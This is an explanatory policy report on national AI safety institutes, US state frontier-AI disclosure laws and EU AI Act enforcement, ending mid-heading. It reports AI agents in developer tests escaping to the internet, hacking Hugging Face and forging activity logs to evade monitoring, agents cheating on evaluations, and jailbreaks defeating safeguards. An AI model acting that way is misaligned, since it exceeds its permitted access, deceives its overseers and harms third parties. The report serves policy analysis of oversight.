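# Policy tools that work alongside a national AI safety institute

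## What does a national AI safety institute do, and what can it not do?

A national AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises government. Most institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a small number of companies build. An institute is usually not a regulator. It examines models with the developer's agreement and passes on or publishes its findings, but the developer or other parts of the state decide how to respond. Governments that want to do more combine the institute with other tools: disclosure laws, powers to test a model or stop its release, liability for harm, technical standards, and conditions on what the state buys.

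### How the institutes spread

Britain and the United States created the first two institutes in the same week of November 2023. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It built on a Frontier AI Taskforce that had started in April with £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The United States placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards.

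Japan followed in February 2024. In May 2024, governments at a second summit in Seoul agreed to link their institutes in an international network, and Singapore made an existing university research centre its institute. Canada and South Korea opened institutes in November 2024. France and India announced theirs in January 2025, and Australia did so on 25 November 2025. The European Union's AI Office also belongs to the network but, unlike the other members, it enforces EU law on general-purpose models.

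| Country | Start | Host body, December 2026 | Public money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | £60 million planned for 2026/27; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| United States | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | $10 million a year |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year |
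| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10 to 20 billion won a year (tentative); at least 30 staff |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years |

Britain spends by far the most. DSIT (2025), the science and technology ministry that then ran the British institute, budgeted £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to maintain existing operations. The extra £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) equals two years of that budget, though the Treasury did not say what period it covers. The American figure has stood at $10 million since March 2024. In the *House Letter FY27 NIST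 CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress note that the last annual appropriation gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, and that the institute's $10 million came out of that $55 million. The United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, therefore funds its institute at roughly an eighth of the British level.

### Renamings and reporting lines

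Several of these bodies appear in older documents under other names. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Ministers said the change reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took it as a sign that the institute would not work on questions such as algorithmic bias.

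The American body has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center would keep testing models under voluntary agreements and would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its work therefore includes arguing against some of the tools that other governments pair with their institutes.

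The second change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. In October, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Apart from replacing "AI" with "SI", the official duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match the June 2025 list almost word for word.

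The international network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which joined before the change and still has "safety" in its own name, shortens the network's new name to NAAIMES.

Reporting lines have changed along with the names. In July 2026 the incoming British prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. AI policy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister's work (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026; Civil Service World, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*), and the institute moved with it.

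In Washington the shift has been less formal. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to work under the president's science and technology director and the National Cyber Director. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. By then the center had no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August.

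### What the institutes do

A national AI safety institute's main work is model evaluation, which means testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Pre-deployment evaluations take place before a model's release, while the developer can still fix problems. The British AI Security Institute lists such testing first among its tasks. CAISI concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in models from rival countries.

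Evaluation depends on research because there is no settled way to measure many of the things an institute wants to test. In May 2024, the British institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and it gives out more than £15 million in grants. In one of its own studies, training a language model to persuade people on political issues made it up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate. NIST's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is a practical concern for any body whose influence depends on its test scores.

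Institutes also help with technical standards, mostly by writing guidelines and advising the committees and companies that draft the standards. They exchange information with government agencies, AI developers and each other. CAISI coordinates its evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. Australia's AI Safety Institute works with the country's signals intelligence agency, has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, and takes part in the network's joint tests. A sister body, the National AI Centre, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses.

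Advising government is an institute's least visible function. The Australian institute is responsible for supplying technical information to existing regulators, since Australia relies largely on general laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. Sometimes an institute advises the head of government directly and in public, as in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote as the institute's directors.

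### One evaluation from agreement to report

A test from late 2024 followed the usual sequence. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. Anthropic then gave the US and British institutes an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the launch.

Staff at the two institutes ran separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and the safeguards meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. In the first three areas, they set the model tasks and compared its results with those of models already on the market. Without that comparison, nobody could tell from a score whether the new model adds to a danger. They tested the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a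 request it should refuse.

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release on 22 October 2024 and published a joint report about four weeks later. Publicly available jailbreaks had defeated the built-in safeguards in most of the US institute's attempts. Other models of the time had the same weakness. The institutes could tell the company, and later the public, that the safeguards were easy to get round, but they could not make Anthropic delay the launch until it had better ones.

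Voluntary testing can still change a product. In a later case, the British institute reportedly found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. The developer had its own reasons to fix them, and an institute can achieve a good deal as long as developers have such reasons.

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download and run it. The US center, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. But such testing can begin only after release, when nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

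### What an institute lacks, and which tools fill the gaps

ABC News compared AI testing with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards for manufacturers. An AI safety institute runs similar tests on AI models, but it depends on developers to give it access, and the results don't lead to binding standards.

The most basic power the institutes lack is the power to compel access to models. In April 2024, Politico reported that many AI companies had not given the institutes their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures. That explanation may well have been sincere, but it also shows that the companies controlled when the institutes got access.

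A disclosure law narrows this gap by requiring developers to give information to a public body or to the public. Such laws often apply to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations, called a compute threshold. They may require a developer to publish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches set danger levels. They may also require incident reporting, which means the developer must tell a public body within a set time when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. An institute can use this information to decide what to test. But the documents give only the developer's account of a model, so outside testers still need access to the model itself.

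Testing powers let a public authority demand access to a model and examine it, or have an institute do so, whether or not the developer agrees. Stop powers address an institute's inability to order changes. They let an authority require a fix, restrict a model's use, delay its release or take it off the market, and an institute's findings could be the evidence for such an order. Whether the institute should hold such powers itself is disputed, partly because developers may share less with a tester that can punish them.

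Standards address a related weakness, which is that nobody has to use an institute's test methods. A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to do something, such as run a test or document a risk. Most standards are voluntary until a law, a contract or a court gives them weight. The EU does this through harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to match the requirements of an EU law. A product that meets one has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. A conformity assessment is the check, by the system's maker or an outside body, that a system meets stated requirements. In this way, a test that an institute invented can become one that a company has to pass.

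None of these measures compensates people who have suffered harm, and an institute cannot award compensation either. Compensation comes through liability, the legal responsibility to pay for damage. Under ordinary negligence rules the victim must prove that the defendant was careless, whereas strict liability requires proof only of the harm and its cause. Legislators sometimes add a safe harbour, which protects a company that has met stated conditions. These could include passing a recognised test. An institute's report may also serve as evidence in court of which dangers a developer knew about or could have discovered.

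Finally, institutes lack buying power. They spend their budgets mainly on staff, research and computing, whereas governments buy software on a large scale and can use public purchasing to set conditions for developers. For example, a ministry can refuse to buy a model unless its developer has submitted it to testing, reports incidents or meets a given standard. The ministry can write these terms into a contract without a new regulator, but they only affect companies that want to sell to the government.

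Safety duties of any of these kinds are called mandatory guardrails when a government makes them legally binding on those who develop or deploy AI. The White House has instead relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. In federal countries, national law may override state or local law, which lawyers call preemption, so the national government can remove guardrails as well as create them.

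### Rules before harm and remedies after it

The tools also apply at different times. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers. An *ex ante* rule, which applies before harm occurs, would have required the developer to test the model for such abilities before release, whether or not an attack followed. Under an *ex post* remedy, which applies after harm occurs, the hospital would sue and a court would decide whether the developer must pay.

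Rules that apply before harm occurs can prevent injuries that money cannot repair. But whoever writes them has to know in advance which danger to look for and which precaution works, and careful developers bear the cost of complying along with careless ones. If the law requires a poor test, every developer still has to pass it. A government that is unsure what to require can try a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which firms test products under relaxed or clarified rules. The British package of October 2026 includes preparatory work on a sandbox for AI agents that defend computer networks.

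Liability requires less of legislators because the developer, who generally knows the model best, chooses the precautions. The prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to choose well. This works less well when the harm exceeds the company's assets, when many people each lose a little, or when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. Compensation after a catastrophe may also fail to remedy the harm.

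Tools that prevent harm and tools that respond to it overlap somewhat. An incident report is written after an event, but its main use is to prevent the next one, and an authority with the power to stop a model can act months after the model goes on sale. An institute can help with both prevention and response. Before release it can supply the tests that a duty depends on, and after an accident it can help a regulator or a court establish what went wrong and whether a competent test would have caught it.

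## What must AI developers disclose to governments, and does disclosure work?

Three US states have passed disclosure laws for frontier models, and all three leave the choice of safety measures largely to the developer. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

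### From a veto to "trust but verify"

California started with a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill also included yearly outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Eight members of Congress from California called the underlying concerns "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

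Newsom then convened a working group of AI experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. A month later Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around that approach, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

In *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind disclosure requirements. They argue that legislators face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a measure that doesn't work, while a late one leaves the public exposed. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Public bodies check the companies'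 claims, and the disclosures and checks give legislators better evidence for the next rule. Some of the paper's contributors have since moved to bodies with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and the California agency that receives incident reports.

Free-market groups have reached similar conclusions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, and says the law's reports are useful mainly as information for later rules.

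If the purpose of disclosure laws is to produce evidence, they succeed when officials learn things that companies would not otherwise have told them.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. It sets the compute threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, chiefly to publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents.

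A developer can usually work out before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition needlessly regulates fairly benign models. But the California legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. The state's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

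The law covers only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

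SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include danger levels, how the developer will respond to them, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer chooses its own measures but must comply with its framework, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

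A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Readers can therefore learn whether an outside body such as an AI safety institute tested the model, though the law does not require the developer to invite one. Developers may use the system card, a technical document that commonly accompanies a new model, as the report, and may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

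**Internal use.** A model can also do harm before its developer releases it. Large developers must send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (OES), summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the summaries stay confidential.

**Incident reporting.** All frontier developers must tell OES about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

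- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

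If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

**Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give employees a way to report concerns internally and anonymously.

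SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed the group. But California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, though it may give less protection to an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule.

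**Penalties.** A large developer that fails to publish or report required information, misleads the public or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as "large".

Several of these provisions were stronger in earlier drafts. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm. Legislators also took risk assessments of internally used models out of the public disclosures.

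### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and she signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's definitions almost word for word.

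The main changes concern reporting speed and supervision. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the attorney general will enforce some duties. The department can also write rules, so New York can tighten some requirements without passing another law.

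Illinois uses the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires incident reports to go to two authorities and risk summaries to be machine-readable, which should make companies easier to compare. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York and Illinois both require large developers to file a disclosure statement and help fund the scheme. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists New York's penalties, and the technology supplier Carahsoft summarises those in Illinois.

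| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
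| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
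| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how all three states prepared for federal rules with clauses that let a developer meet certain state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, these clauses cover incident reporting. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires comparable audits.

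### One break-in under the three laws

Suppose that in early 2027, when all three laws are in effect, a developer tests an AI agent on its own network. The agent finds a software flaw, reaches the internet, breaks into another company's server and copies some files. Engineers shut the agent down. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $2 million.

The developer does not have to report this incident to any of the three states. An autonomous cyberattack can create a catastrophic risk under all three laws, but $2 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer also lost control of the agent, but that counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

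Suppose the agent also forged its activity logs to hide from the developer's monitoring. The event becomes reportable if the test was not designed to provoke deception and the forgery shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If engineers establish all this at noon on Monday 1 March, the developer must notify New York's office and both Illinois authorities by noon on Thursday 4 March, and California's OES by 16 March.

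If the server belonged to a hospital and the attack put patients in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority, provided the attack counted as a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule only shortens the deadline for reporting such incidents. As the three laws are worded, a break-in that endangers patients may not have to be reported at all if it has not yet injured anyone and the developer was not deceived.

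An AI safety institute would want to know how the agent escaped so that it could test other models for the same behaviour. None of the laws requires anyone to send it the report. After strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security, officials in California and Illinois may forward reports to the federal government, which includes the American institute, CAISI. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities". The British institute is less likely to see one because the California and Illinois lists of permitted recipients include no foreign bodies, though New York's wording might be broad enough to cover them. An institute cannot obtain the reports through a public-records request either, because all three states exempt them. In California, a safety employee could lawfully report the matter directly to a federal authority, but an institute cannot rely on such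 tips.

### The first year of SB 53

OpenAI disclosed that in the summer of 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test had gained unauthorised internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, OES's deputy director for homeland security, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's SB 53.

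The forged logs make that conclusion debatable. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so the exclusion may not apply. To be reportable, the forgery also had to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't define that phrase, and the developer is the first to interpret it. OES told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". According to the same article, SB 53 also didn't cover incidents, disclosed later, in which systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

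The public therefore learned about the largest known incident from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. Under limits set by the company, they examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and agreed not to assess how well its safeguards or response had worked. A mandatory report could also have been short, since SB 53 requires only the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. But the state would have received it within a fixed time, whether or not the company wanted to publish anything.

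Nobody outside government knows how many incident reports OES has received, because the reports are confidential and the agency's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed.

The published frameworks are also weak evidence of the law's effect, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, as the legislature noted in SB 53. The law added a duty to follow the frameworks, but outsiders can't easily check whether companies do. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She favours stronger rules, but the law gave the state no routine inspections or audits that could show whether companies are complying.

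Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Evidence of a danger led to calls for better rules, much as advocates of "trust but verify" had predicted, but that evidence did not come through the law's reporting system.

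### Can companies write their own rules?

Critics of SB 53 object that it lets each company write the standard the state will judge it by. The law may reward vague frameworks, because a developer that promises to halt a release at a precise danger level risks a penalty if it releases anyway, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" risks very little. A developer under commercial pressure can also weaken its framework, as long as it explains the change.

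Defenders reply that a legislature would probably choose worse tests than the companies do, and would take years to correct them. Published frameworks also let researchers, customers and rival firms see which companies have promised less. These are good reasons to let companies draft the first version, but they don't explain why only the companies should check the result. New York's demand for detail and its power to write rules address vagueness, and the Illinois audits address compliance. Singer and colleagues themselves say California has yet to settle how detailed frameworks should be and needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system.

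A second dispute concerns harm inside the laboratory. Under SB 53, frameworks must address internal use, and large developers must summarise their assessments of the risk for OES. But most of the categories for incident reporting require injury or catastrophic damage. A lower threshold would give OES more trivial reports to sort, but it would also capture near misses, which provide evidence without anyone being hurt. Because the law is meant to gather evidence for later rules, the case for collecting near misses is stronger than it would be under most laws, at least when an agent has got out of its developer's network.

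Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the OpenAI hack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have advanced state policy by about two years. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead. Nobody can know whether mandatory audits would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

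### California's November 2026 plan

On 18 November 2026 California proposed to go well beyond disclosure. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. One of the experts, Stanford professor Rob Reich, was previously a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

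Under the plan, the state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, report a wider range of incidents, and maintain verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

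The plan responds to several weaknesses exposed in the first year, but it has no legal force. Newsom has already signed two related laws, one on organisations that verify AI safety and another creating a state register of AI auditors. The rest needs legislation, and lawmakers introduced two bills on the first day of the new session in December. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would make developers assess severe threats both before using a model internally and before releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and OES could suspend a model's training, use or release.

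The other bill, SB 27 by state senator Josh Becker, would extend disclosure to how developers divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Developers would publish this monthly, subject to independent verification. OES could then limit the share that goes to frontier research and require a minimum for reducing risks. Both bills could conflict with a draft federal act that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

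## Who can demand tests of a model or stop its release?

The European Commission already has much of the authority that California's legislators are seeking. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, have experts test it, and order the developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the European market. Congress has not given any US federal agency comparable powers over AI models. Federal officials instead negotiate access with developers, though in June 2026 they used export-control law to make one company withdraw two models.

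A tester may run the same experiments under a statute as under an agreement, but the two differ when a developer refuses access or disagrees with the government about what the results mean. A statute sets out in advance who decides, on what grounds and with what right of appeal, while the outcome under an agreement depends on how much the developer and the government need each other.

### Which models the EU's rules cover

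The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Every developer that offers one in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These rules are already in force, but the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

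Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the three US state disclosure laws, and the Act has no revenue threshold, so it covers more companies. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so models that power AI agents can be included.

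Developers must notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will qualify, even during training. They must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

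The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, turns them into specific steps. Under its safety chapter, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company writes a safety framework before releasing a model and sets out what will trigger an evaluation. It must decide whether the risks are acceptable before continuing development or deployment. The chapter also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, while California's SB 53 allows 15.

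OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. Signatories can demonstrate compliance more easily until a harmonised standard exists, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

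### From a request for documents to a recall

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. It treats informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and uses its formal powers when they are not enough. Those powers increase in severity:

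1. The AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and information.
2. If these do not settle the matter, or if the Act's panel of 60 independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can demand access to the model. It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed.
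4. It can have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules or obstructing any of these steps. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing a request for information is enough to be fined. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

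For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is therefore 3% of that, or $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the highest penalty for one violation of SB 53. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million.

A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model in Europe, and the AI Office has to notice a problem before it can act. The office may lack the resources to notice problems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

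Enforcement may also strain relations with the United States, since most of the companies concerned are American. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had treated the EU's rules on digital markets.

### The first inquiries and the research exemption

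The first cases concern the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents in the summer of 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

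By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not yet fined either company or restricted a model. But its statutory power did give the AI Office one advantage, because when it was dissatisfied with voluntary disclosure, it could ask again under threat of a possible fine.

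It is unclear whether the Act covers the break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and both companies were running tests when their agents escaped. Some lawyers conclude that the AI Office cannot act. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act's wording partly supports the Commission. Developers must assess systemic risks that may stem "from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use, and must notify the Commission of a qualifying model while they are still building it. These duties would achieve little if the law ignored everything that happened before release. The lawyers can answer that the exemption is explicit, and that a general duty to assess risk does not cancel it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world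 conditions, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to reach Hugging Face.

A ruling for the companies would put some of the most dangerous tests outside the AI Office's authority, but it would not necessarily exempt all internal use. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to write its commercial software has arguably put it into service, even if no customer ever sees the model.

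### Washington's voluntary framework

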